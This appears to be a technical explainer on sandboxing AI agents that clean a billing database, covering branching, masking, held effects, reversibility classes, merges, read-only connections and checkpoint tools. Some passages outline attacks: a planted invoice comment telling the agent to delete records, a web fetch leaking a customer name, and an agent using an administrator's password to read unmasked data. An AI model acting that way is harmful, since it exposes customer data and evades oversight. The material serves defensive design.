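### How much storage the branches need

With shared storage, the total is the size of the original plus the changes on each branch:

total = original + (changes on branch 1 + changes on branch 2 + … + changes on branch *n*)

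If 20 agents each have their own branch of a 500 GB billing database and each changes 0.5 GB, the total storage is 500 + (20 × 0.5) = 510 GB. Giving each agent a full copy would bring the total to 500 + (20 × 500) = 10,500 GB, about 20 times as much.

"Changes" here means the pages a branch stores, which can be much larger than the rows the agent edited. If an agent deletes 200 short duplicate invoices from 200 different pages, the branch has to store 200 new pages, or about 1.6 MB. That amount is trivial, but an agent that updates one field in every row of a large table may rewrite the entire table. Xata's *What is database branching?* estimates that modifying 5% of the data in a branch uses about 5% more storage.

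Masking also rewrites data, and Neon acknowledges that the masked columns add to a customer's storage bill. How much they add depends on whether the company masks the data before or after creating the agents' branches. Suppose masking rewrites 40 GB of the billing database. If the company masks one branch and creates the 20 agents' branches from it, the total is 500 + 40 + (20 × 0.5) = 550 GB. If it creates 20 branches from production and masks each one, the total is 500 + 20 × (40 + 0.5) = 1,310 GB.

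A company's bill doesn't always follow the formula. Databricks charges only for the changed data on a branch with an expiry date, but charges for a permanent branch as if it were an independent database. If somebody removes the expiry dates from all 20 branches, the company pays for about 10,500 GB, even though the branches still share storage. Expiry dates lower the bill and also limit how long customer data can stay on a branch.

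### Where the unmasked data remain

A company can mask data before it reaches the agent's copy, after it arrives, or each time the agent runs a query. The agent might see the same invented name in every case, but where the real name remains depends on when the company masks it.

*Database Lab data masking and obfuscation*, a guide to a tool that clones PostgreSQL databases, compares several of these arrangements. If production exports masked data, the real values never leave it. But the export adds load to production unless the company runs it from a second protected copy. The exported data also have a different physical layout, so query speeds measured on them predict production speeds less reliably. If the tool instead clones the database exactly and masks values at query time, the layout is identical, but the clone contains all the real values.

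PostgreSQL Anonymizer can also mask rows as they arrive at a replica. When a new invoice or customer arrives from production, a trigger masks the row before the replica stores it, so customer data on the replica stay current and masked. The masking rules have to be in place before the first row arrives. In one of the tutorial's exercises, the reader adds a rule for job titles after replication has started, and the earlier rows still show people's real job titles until the reader masks them separately.

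| When masking happens | Where real values remain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| During export from production | Production only | Extra load on production; different physical layout |
| On arrival at a replica | Production only, if every rule is in place beforehand | A late rule leaves earlier rows unmasked |
| On a branch, after its creation | Production, and the branch until masking finishes | The agent has to wait; masked data take up storage |
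| At query time | Production and the agent's copy | Accounts without masking still see everything |

For an agent, masking at query time is the weakest of these because it depends on which account the agent uses. If the billing agent obtains an administrator's password, it can log in to its copy as the administrator and read the real customer records. On a replica that masked the rows as they arrived, the same password would reveal only masked records. In PostgreSQL Anonymizer's tutorial, even the owner of the replica sees only invented company names.

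Masking a branch after its creation is nearly as strong, provided nobody can rewind the branch. Neon's storage keeps earlier versions of its pages, including the unmasked customer table. Neon currently doesn't let users restore anonymised branches to an earlier state. This restriction is a useful safeguard for a shadow tier, though Neon's documentation lists it as a limitation.

Neon has announced that it plans to switch its anonymised branches to masking at query time, which would avoid the extra storage. In the example above, this would save 40 GB if the company masks one shared branch, or 800 GB if it masks all 20. But the agent's branch would then contain real customer records behind the masking rules, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as production.

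## The case for working on live systems and holding back effects until they are checked

A session in a shadow tier ends with a list of changes, and the duplicate invoices stay in production until somebody applies them. Advocates of held effects think this puts the safeguard in the wrong place. They argue that an agent's experiments on a disposable copy harm nobody, and that the danger comes when its work reaches customers, as any useful work eventually must. They would let the agent work on the live systems from the start, store each change it requests, and check the changes just before they take effect.

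The idea comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a bank transfer fails after the debit but before the credit, the database cancels the debit. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this to an agent's whole task. The task commits, making its effects permanent, only if it meets its conditions and preserves certain rules. Otherwise the system reverses what the agent has done or compensates for it.

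### Why the check covers the whole task

Many agent products already check each tool call before running it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises the failures and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. The billing agent could expose customer data in a similar way if it read the customer table, wrote a report on the duplicates and emailed it to the supplier of the faulty import software.

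They also state the argument formally. Let H be the full history of a task and π(H) the part of it available to a particular check. If π(H) = π(H′) for a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, the check cannot reliably stop one and allow the other. For example, a filter that receives only the text of an email can't determine whether a list of company names came from a public website or from the customer table. The argument is sound, but it applies to every check, including Cordon's. Cordon records which results went into which later steps, but not the model's reasoning.

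### How Cordon stages and releases a task

Cordon is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. If the billing agent worked through it, the cleanup would go as follows:

1. Cordon opens a transaction for the task and attaches every tool call to it. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation.
2. The agent reads live data, and Cordon gives each result a label.
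3. When the agent changes something, Cordon stores the change in a shadow view. The agent sees its own changes when it reads again, but nobody else does.
4. When the agent tries to send an email, Cordon puts the message in an outbox. The entry includes the recipient, the content, the agent's permission to send it, and a unique code that prevents a second copy from going out after a crash.
5. Throughout the task, Cordon records which results each change and message derives from. A report based on the customer table keeps its link to that table even if it quotes none of the rows.
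6. At the end, Cordon validates the changes, the messages and their origins together.
7. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold a single message for a person's approval, which then covers only that message, that recipient and a limited time.

The prototype's shadow view works on files. To stage invoice deletions, the company would need an equivalent for databases, such as the view and triggers in agent-cow.

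Chen and colleagues state the commit condition as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E its outward effects, W its writes and D its deletions. Cₜ is the set of constraints at time t, which are what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the company's policy. The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". A task may therefore commit only if it meets these constraints, all its outward effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its changes. The constraints are tied to a time because they can change. If the employee calls off the cleanup while the agent is working, a task that was valid when it began is no longer valid.

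Most of the difficulty is in defining "valid", which takes nine rules. One forbids any path from secret data to an unauthorised recipient. Another prevents untrusted text from justifying a sensitive change, so an invoice comment telling the agent to delete a customer's records would not justify the deletion. The nine rules cover data movement and the agent's authority, but not its judgement. If the agent has permission to delete duplicates and mistakes a genuine invoice for one, the deletion could satisfy all nine. The company would have to add its own check, for instance that every payment still belongs to an invoice afterwards.

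### The trial of 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to an effect that violated a policy. In one, a routine-looking helper command changed a file that controls logins. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work.

| Setup | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
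| Plain execution | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues designed the workflows, the imitations of rival defences and Cordon itself. They chose risks that become visible only across a whole task, which Cordon is designed to catch, and Cordon's rules also define what counts as a violation in such tests. A perfect score under these conditions is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but little evidence of how it would handle harms they didn't think of or an attacker who knows the rules. The 14 also needs careful interpretation, because the workflows combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk but each faced only one kind of defence. A company that used several together might stop more.

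Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with it as without it. In the 45 risky workflows, tasks took an average of 31.35 seconds under a policy of approving every request and 25.55 seconds under plain execution.

Holding back effects does not hide customer data from the model, so a company that wants both protections must also mask the data.

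### Acting without knowing the result

An agent doesn't know how its actions will turn out while they are on hold. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, a product that has this limitation and runs agents on software projects hosted on GitHub. The agent can read a project but can't change it. Its requests to post comments or propose code go into a buffer, and other software checks them after the agent exits. The checks can restrict the types of action, limit how many are allowed (for example, three code proposals per run), and remove secrets and web addresses.

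A second AI model then checks for leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this model returns a pass or fail and has no write permission. If it returns a pass, separate jobs with write permission carry out the requests.

The agent receives an identifier for each request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the identifier confirms only that the system has recorded the request. The agent can use it to make one action depend on another, so that the second never runs if the first fails. This is enough when the agent can plan everything in advance, but not when a billing agent has to issue a refund, read the payment provider's reply and decide what to do next.

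*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by holding only some actions. It runs reversible actions immediately, so the agent gets real replies, and undoes them if the task fails. It delays local file changes and irreversible actions, such as emails, until the task commits. For a holiday booking, the agent would reserve the flight and hotel at once, but the confirmation email would wait. If the flight booking failed, Atomix would cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, and discard the email. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have.

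That result depends on correct labels. If a developer labels the email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the message immediately. Undoing an effect is also weaker than holding it back, because the hotel sees the reservation before the task has succeeded. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposed a common set of labels called Reversibility Classes. The table applies them to the billing system.

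| Class | Meaning | Billing example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Search for matching invoices | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Correct a date on an internal record after saving the old one | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Charge a card, if a refund for a small fee is acceptable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
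| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access also belong here | Remove a clerk's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Email a customer | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the previous state in full. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state on its own. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the agent deletes invoice 1042. If the company saved a copy first, the deletion meets the first condition. It fails the second if the agent's account can delete invoices but not create them, and it fails the third if the receipt job has already emailed the customer.

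The specification is less strict about that email than the third condition suggests. When a change triggers a notification as a side effect, the current convention is to rate the change by whether the agent can restore the record. The deletion could therefore still count as R1, which would mislead the billing company. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

Reviewers can also disagree about individual tools. The project drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi later rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a co-author, so the comparison doesn't measure how accurate the labels are, but it suggests that two careful companies could label the same tool differently.

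A company could block any action that an agent can't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The software looked for a sequence of actions that would reverse each proposed change, and refused the change if it found none or if the weakest step scored below a threshold. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The stronger models often did worse. For example, gpt-oss-120B's score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the loss may have been worth it. Still, a billing agent that can never send an email or take a payment isn't much use, which is why most designs require a person's approval instead.

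### How often the agent would have to ask

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the number of approvals by applying several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counting the points where each policy would have paused the agent. They compared a rule based on whether a tool reads or writes with a guard based on their classes. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard also counts any tool that could send data out as R4, unless the company has approved every destination.

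In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, while the read/write rule would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule, so the extra coverage required only nine more approvals.

All 11 additional catches come from the decision to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak. This precaution is reasonable, because an attacker could instruct the billing agent to open a page whose address contains a customer's name, which would reveal the name to the website's owner. But when Waghmare and Sufi treated web fetches as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 of 29, the same as the simpler rule. A read/write rule that counted web fetches as writes might have done as well as the guard, so the replay is better evidence for caution about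 web access than for the five classes.

The 29 runs were also selected from 47 successful attacks, because in the other 18 the researchers couldn't tell which action was responsible. Both policies also require frequent approvals from people. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a pause. An employee who has to approve something in most tasks may stop reading the requests carefully. The replay can't measure this because nobody answered the requests.

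### Why promotion should repeat the operation

Promoting changes from a shadow tier requires the same step as committing them in a held-effects system, and masking makes that step harder. The crudest method is to replace the live tables with the branch. This would put the masked data's invented customers into production. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would also erase every change made in production after the company created the branch.

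Copying only the rows that differ seems safer. Netlify, which hosts websites and their databases, offers a tool that compares a branch with production, lists the rows added or modified on the branch, and copies the selected ones to production. It never deletes production data, so it doesn't list rows that are missing from the branch.

Netlify didn't design its tool for masked branches. Suppose a billing database has 5,000 customers, and the agent deletes 200 duplicate invoices on a masked branch. The tool would list all 5,000 customers as modified, because masking changed their names, but none of the 200 deletions. If an employee applied the whole list to production, it would replace the customers' real names with invented ones and leave the duplicate invoices in place.

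New rows can also conflict. If the agent creates a corrected invoice on the branch, the database may number it 1050 while a clerk creates a different invoice 1050 in production. The tool would show one modified invoice, and applying the change would overwrite the clerk's invoice. Netlify suggests long random identifiers for tables where this could happen, since two branches are very unlikely to generate the same one.

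It is better to repeat the operation in production than to merge the branch's data. Neon doesn't merge a branch's data into the original database, and tells developers to rerun tested changes to the database's structure on production. The company could repeat the invoice operation in two ways, which can give different results.

The company could rerun the agent's rule on production, such as "delete the later of two invoices with the same customer, amount and date". But if a customer makes two identical purchases after the company creates the branch, the rule will delete a genuine invoice that nobody reviewed. The company could instead delete the 200 invoices by number, which affects only those the agent examined. Either way, the commands mustn't contain masked values, because a command to delete the invoices of an invented email address, for example, would match nothing in production.

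A person can review the list before anyone applies it. *GitLake* (2026), a design for large data stores, treats human approval of the merge as a possible boundary between an agent's branch and production, but warns that approval alone doesn't ensure correctness. For example, the list may be out of date by the time the reviewer approves it.

### When production has changed in the meantime

Suppose invoice 1042 is a duplicate of invoice 1041, with the same customer (customer 7), amount (£120) and date (3 March). The agent deletes 1042 on its branch in the morning, and an employee approves the deletion in the afternoon. Someone may have edited the invoice in between, so the company can use a version check or a condition check before the deletion goes ahead. For a version check, the database gives each invoice a number that goes up with every edit, and allows the deletion only if 1042's number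 hasn't changed since the morning. A condition check allows the deletion only if 1042 still belongs to customer 7 and has the same amount and date.

| Change in production since the morning | Is the deletion still right? | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk adds an internal note to 1042 | Yes | Blocks it | Allows it |
| A clerk corrects the amount of 1042 to £150 | Probably not | Blocks it | Blocks it |
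| The customer pays 1042, and the payment goes into a separate table | No | Allows it | Allows it |
| A clerk deletes 1041 as the duplicate | No | Allows it | Allows it |

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these checks on 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL. They changed the data just before each write, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the write unsafe. The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases and the condition check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write when the conditions covered the danger. With no check, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe. The researchers set the mix of cases, so the percentages don't predict how often a real company would see conflicts.

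They also tried five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, and the condition check missed all of them. Two involved changes in other tables, like the payment in the example, and the version check missed those as well. In 100 trials, looking in the other table before deleting worked when the other record was already there, but failed every time another program was writing the record at that moment. Requiring both programs to lock the row first, so that one waits until the other has finished, worked in all 100. The billing company would therefore have to change the software that records payments as well as the agent's environment.

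The software around the agent should also track version numbers itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes gave a number other than the one they had seen. When the software used its own record, none did. Explaining clearly why an action was blocked also helps. Models that were told only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy, retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When the message named the failed condition and gave the current value, this fell to 1.6%. These were small open models, and stronger ones may respond better to a vague message.

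If the branch and production have both changed in many places, a three-way merge can combine them. It compares each with their common starting point, keeps any change that only one side made, and reports a conflict where both changed the same row. In Git4Data, the company can then stop the merge, keep production's row or keep the branch's row. Gou and colleagues compare whole rows, so the earlier case of invoice 1043, where the agent corrects the date and a clerk corrects the amount, counts as a conflict. Choosing either row loses one of the corrections.

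The case in the last line of the table is worse because it produces no conflict. The agent deletes 1042 and keeps 1041, while the clerk deletes 1041 and keeps 1042. They changed different rows, so the merge accepts both deletions, leaving the company with no record of the £120. Gou and colleagues list this kind of problem as unsolved in general. The company could prevent it here by requiring at least one invoice from each group of duplicates to remain, provided it also makes simultaneous deletions run one at a time.

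Later changes matter again if the company needs to undo a mistake it finds after promotion. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, then a person edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the person's edit in all four versions of the test, while a three-way merge removed only the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also deleted the row. A company that wrongly deleted 50 invoices should therefore restore only those invoices, not the whole database from the night before.

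### GitHub's ladder from reports to direct writes

A company doesn't have to choose one arrangement permanently. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends giving an agent more freedom in four steps:

| Step | What happens to the agent's writes | What the billing company could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | The agent only reports its findings | Whether it can recognise duplicates |
| Staged | The system shows a preview of each write and doesn't carry it out | Whether it would delete the right invoices |
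| Shadow evaluation | The agent writes to a disposable target outside production | Whether the deletions work, and what state they leave behind |
| Direct writes | The writes reach production | How it performs on real work |

Staged mode is enough when the main doubt is whether the agent will make the right decisions. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a preview includes the full content of each proposed action, and a team can stage one type of action while others run normally. The billing company could let the agent add notes to invoices but only preview its deletions. A preview can't show whether two agents would delete each other's surviving copies, or whether an account lacks a permission it needs. For problems like these, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, which runs the real write path against a safe target.

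GitHub also advises teams to record the agent's prediction when it makes each decision, rather than reconstruct it from logs later. The billing company could then compare the agent's list of duplicates with what clerks eventually decided. It should note who made each later correction, because an edit by another automated program is poor evidence that the agent was wrong. Production remains the authority throughout, and the shadow target should stay small and disposable so that nobody starts to depend on it.

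Shadow evaluation here is a temporary stage, but an agent can work in a shadow tier permanently. Even at the top of the ladder, the agent in GitHub's own product doesn't have write permission, and its requests still wait in the buffer until the checks are complete. The guidance doesn't specify how many successful previews or shadow runs justify the next step, so each team has to decide for itself.

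## Whether every write is caught, and at what cost

A shadow tier protects production only if all of the agent's writes go to the branch. A credential that works only on the branch keeps most of them there. But a company may also give the agent a second, "read-only" connection for looking things up in production or a replica, and connections described this way vary widely in how strongly they prevent writes.

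### What "read-only" can mean

| Arrangement | What prevents a write | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | Only the model's obedience | Any write the agent's credential allows |
| A filter on the query text | Software that rejects commands such as DELETE | A query that looks like a read but changes data |
| A database account without write permission | The database's own permission checks | A function that runs with someone else's permissions |
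| A separate replica | The replica accepts changes only from production | A function that contacts another system, or a login to production itself |

Lemkin's eleven warnings to Replit's agent were a rule in the prompt. A filter is stronger, but it has to infer what a query will do from its text. A simple filter might accept anything that begins with SELECT, the database command for reading. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this doesn't show that a query only reads, because a query can call functions. For example, the billing database might have a function called reserve_invoice_number, which takes the next free number and returns it. If the agent runs "SELECT reserve_invoice_number()" to see what the numbers look like, it uses one up. A SELECT query could also call a function that deletes an invoice.

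Labels on tools have a similar weakness. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only. According to the standard, these marks are untrustworthy unless their source is trusted. Waghmare and Sufi compared the marks with their own draft labels for 481 tools. For 20 of the tools, a policy based on the marks would have let the agent proceed without asking, while the draft labels called for approval. The draft labels are uncertain too. During the review, an AI model rated a browser's search tool as having no effects and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

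A database account without write permission is a better safeguard, because the database checks permissions when it runs the query, however the query is worded. Functions are again the exception, because a PostgreSQL function can run with the permissions of its owner instead of the account that calls it, and by default every account may call a new function. If an administrator wrote such a function to delete invoices, an account that can only read tables may be able to use it. The company therefore has to review the functions as well as the tables.

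A replica closes this gap for its own data because it accepts only the changes it copies from production, so even the administrator's function fails there. But like an unprotected Neon branch, a standard PostgreSQL replica has the same passwords as production, so the agent's password would also work on production. The safest of these connections combines a replica with an account that has no write permission and a network rule that blocks the route to production.

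### Harm from queries that only read

A read-only query can still disrupt a live system. For example, an agent looking for duplicates might compare each of ten million invoices with every other. That is about 50 trillion pairs, and the query could occupy the server for hours while customers wait for their bills to load.

Less obviously, an agent can block other users just by reading. When it reads the invoice table, PostgreSQL places a light lock on the table until the agent's transaction ends. Clerks can still edit invoices, but nobody can change the table's structure. If an engineer tries to add a column, the command has to wait for the agent, and later queries on the table have to wait for the engineer's command. An agent that opens a transaction, reads one invoice and then spends ten minutes on its next step could stop the whole billing system this way. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and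 colleagues, 2026) points out that long transactions also force the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away.

Agents make such problems more likely because they send so many queries, many of which repeat work. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, make 50 attempts at each question in a standard database test set. They divided the database's plan for each query into parts. Often fewer than 10–20% of the parts of a given size were distinct, and the rest repeated work from other attempts. A database could reuse the results of repeated parts, but a company can protect production more simply by sending the agent to a replica or a branch with its own computing power.

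### Writes that an undo feature misses

Many coding tools let a user rewind an agent's changes, but some record only part of what the agent does, so they may not replace a disposable copy. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, its file checkpoints track changes an agent makes through the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. An agent can also change files by running a command, without using any of these tools.

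Conductor, which makes software for running coding agents, explains the cause in *How we built checkpointing*. Such systems save a file's contents just before the agent uses its editing tool, so they miss changes made by package managers, code generators and linters (programs that check code and can correct it). Conductor considers this gap serious because a button that resets 90% of an agent's work is very different from one that resets all of it.

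In the billing example, the agent might write a script with its editing tool and then run it. If the script overwrote a file listing the invoices a clerk had already checked, a rewind would remove the script but leave the list damaged.

The remedy is to record changes at a point every write must pass through. A copy-on-write branch does this for a database, because its storage receives every change, whichever tool the agent used. Some products now capture more by default. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, for example, describes automatic checkpoints that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases.

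### Why a database branch is not enough

Even a branch that catches every database write leaves out the programs that use the database. In their work on environments for agents, Ang and colleagues describe an agent that loads data in Python, installs some packages, inspects the structure of a database, and then sets out to try several alternative structures.

If the environment branches only the database, the Python program still holds the old database structure in memory. It may query a column that no longer exists on its branch, or have no record of a new one. If the environment branches only the Python program, each copy has the right structure in memory, but all the copies share one database, so an experimental change made by one appears in the others.

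The same leak could spoil a comparison of two rules for removing duplicate invoices. One copy of the agent's program deletes the later invoice of each pair, and the other deletes whichever invoice the customer hasn't paid. If both copies inherited an open connection to the same database, the second would find one invoice already deleted from many of the pairs and report far too few duplicates, yet both results would look plausible.

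Copying the entire computer each time would be slow, so the environment has to identify everything the running session depends on, including open files and cached information. This can be even harder when the session uses several data stores. *Chronos* (2026) addresses agents that work across more than one kind of database. The usual approach for such agents is to branch each store separately and coordinate the branches.

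The terminal's state is easy to overlook. A command often relies on earlier ones that chose a folder, set a variable or started a background program, and many sandboxes lose this context because they run each command in a new terminal. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) tests how much this loss matters on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. The lab compared 20 independent attempts at each task with a tree search, in which the agent returns to promising intermediate states and tries different next steps.

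| Method | What it restores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate attempts | Nothing; each attempt starts afresh | Under 30% of tasks solved after more than two hours |
| Tree search with Docker | Files | About the same |
| Tree search with a modified Podman | Files and program memory | Worse |
| Tree search with Waypoint | Files, program memory and the terminal session | The same level in under 10 minutes, then higher |

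Docker and Podman are common programs for running containers. Podman restored more than Docker did but performed worse. DAPLab says this is because Podman's checkpoints took longer and the missing terminal state confused the agent. The test doesn't separate these two causes, and DAPLab built Waypoint itself, but it is reasonable to conclude that restoring most of a session can be worse than restoring only its files.

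After a rollback, the messages in the model's context still describe deletions that have been undone, so the model may proceed as if the duplicates were gone. Erasing those messages would remove the evidence that the attempt failed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps them and adds a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that state.

### How quickly a whole session can be saved

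Agents that try many alternatives need fast checkpoints. DAPLab's tool for this, Checkpoint-lite, has since been renamed (*Waypoint*, 2026). In preliminary tests by Ang and colleagues, it saved a file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, while a container took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB. Checkpoint-lite is faster because it shares unchanged files between versions instead of packaging them again.

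Those 66 milliseconds cover only files. Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB of files and program memory together, while Podman with a standard checkpointing program took 8.84 seconds. This comparison is a fairer guide for an agent with running programs, and the sixfold speedup is still useful.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, started from the observation that an agent changes very little at each step. In searches by a coding agent, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox saves only these differences:

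1. When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox freezes the layer that holds its latest file changes and puts an empty layer on top for the next ones.
2. It makes a frozen duplicate of the running program, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something.
3. To roll back, it switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new program from the matching duplicate.

Dong and colleagues compared it with two other sandboxes on repairs to real software projects:

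| Sandbox | Average time to save | Average time to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. If the frozen duplicate is no longer in memory, DeltaBox restores the program from disk in 9.29 ms. These times aren't directly comparable with Checkpoint-lite's, because the two groups used different machines and workloads.

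In an optional mode, DeltaBox deals sensibly with commands that are supposed only to read. To save memory, it skips the full checkpoint after commands on a list of harmless ones, such as those that display or search a file. But it also checks whether any files under its control have changed, and keeps any changes regardless of the command. This second check, which a filter on query text lacks, means that a mistake in the list doesn't lose a write.

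DeltaBox is fast partly because it covers less. All the branches of a task share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the project folder it manages. If the agent's script writes elsewhere on the machine, a rollback doesn't undo the change, and the other branches can see it. E2B and CubeSandbox use separate virtual machines, which are slower but isolate more.

DeltaBox also cannot undo writes to a database on another server. If the billing agent works on a database branch hosted by Neon, DeltaBox will restore the agent's program but leave the invoices deleted. Planarian covers this case by placing software between the agent and the database. When the agent changes a row, this software saves the original values in the same transaction, and a rollback writes them back. Guo and colleagues found that managing state this way added 1–3% to the time agents took on system and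 database tasks. Until the rollback, however, other users of the database see the agent's changes, so this method should supplement a branch, not replace it.

### How BranchBench tests databases

If the database has a branching feature of its own, the environment can use that instead. The Columbia group built BranchBench to find out how well such features would cope with agents that create branches constantly. The benchmark runs scripted workers in place of real agents, and each worker repeats a loop:

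1. **Branch.** Choose an existing state of the database, create a branch from it and connect.
2. **Mutate.** Change data, the structure of tables, or both.
3. **Evaluate.** Run queries that test or score the result.
4. **Prune.** Delete the branch, with a probability that depends on the workload.

The five workloads imitate different tasks. In software development, agents add features and test them on separate branches. In data cleaning, they try several repairs for each error and compare the results. In failure reproduction, they look for the transaction that caused a fault. Tree search extends the most promising of many states, and simulation runs 1,000 random futures side by side.

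Reproducing a failure takes few branches. Suppose the faulty billing import had 1,000 transactions, and one of them attached payments to the wrong invoices. The agent creates a branch from just before the import, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the payments. If they are already wrong, it replays the first 250 on a new branch; otherwise, it replays the first 750. Each test halves the number of transactions that could be at fault, so the agent needs about log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 branches.

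Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Dolt, Xata, Tiger Data and ordinary PostgreSQL. For Dolt they used DoltgreSQL, the version that accepts PostgreSQL's commands. Each workload had a limit of two hours, and no system completed all five. Neon and Dolt got furthest with branches that last:

| Workload | Steps required | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | Completed |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | Completed | Completed |
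| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | Completed |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 (3%) | 170 (17%) |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Failed, with no final count |

No system completed all five workloads, but at least one system completed each workload except the tree search. Dolt completed three. Ordinary PostgreSQL completed failure reproduction and simulation, because both workloads discard each branch immediately after testing it. Tiger Data completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed none, but this is weak evidence about its technology because the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests.

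### Why Neon and Dolt fail in opposite ways

Neon gives each branch its own computing power, which makes queries fast but requires starting a new database server every time. It was about 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. It also allowed only 20 branches to be active at once, which is why it stopped so early in the tree search. *BranchBench* (Ang, Weldon and colleagues, 2026), a shorter workshop paper, reports that this limit applied even on Neon's most expensive plan, though Neon describes it as a soft limit.

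Dolt creates a branch almost instantly because it only adds a pointer to an existing version. But all its branches run in one server process and compete for the same processors and disk. Its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, except for single-row reads, which were faster. The slowest were joins, which combine tables, and range reads, which fetch neighbouring rows. In a separate test of range reads, Neon's total capacity grew with each added branch up to its limit, while Dolt's stopped growing at four branches.

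The comparison was unequal because the researchers used Neon's online service, which adds network delays, but ran Dolt on their own server. They argue that the main differences are too large for the setup to explain.

The storage results need more caution. In the software development workload, Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt used 93.1 MB, a 43-fold difference. The agents in this workload add columns and fill them with data, which rewrites many of the pages that branches would otherwise share. But Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps, and its storage figures began 15 minutes into each run and then updated once an hour, so the researchers treat the figure as a rough order of magnitude. The 43-fold difference also doesn't apply in general. In data cleaning, Dolt used 94.1 MB and Neon used 4.7 MB, although Neon again completed far fewer steps.

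### What has changed since the tests

The experiments described in DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) were run in March 2026, and some of the results are already out of date. In *BranchBench* (2026), published in early June, DoltHub, the maker of Dolt, accepted that Dolt's reads were too slow and wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a 4,000-fold gap. It added that where Dolt is slower, most queries take two to five times as long. It also objected that the benchmark compares branches through separate connections, although Dolt can query several branches in one command. That ability contradicts the researchers' statement that no system they examined can combine data across branches.

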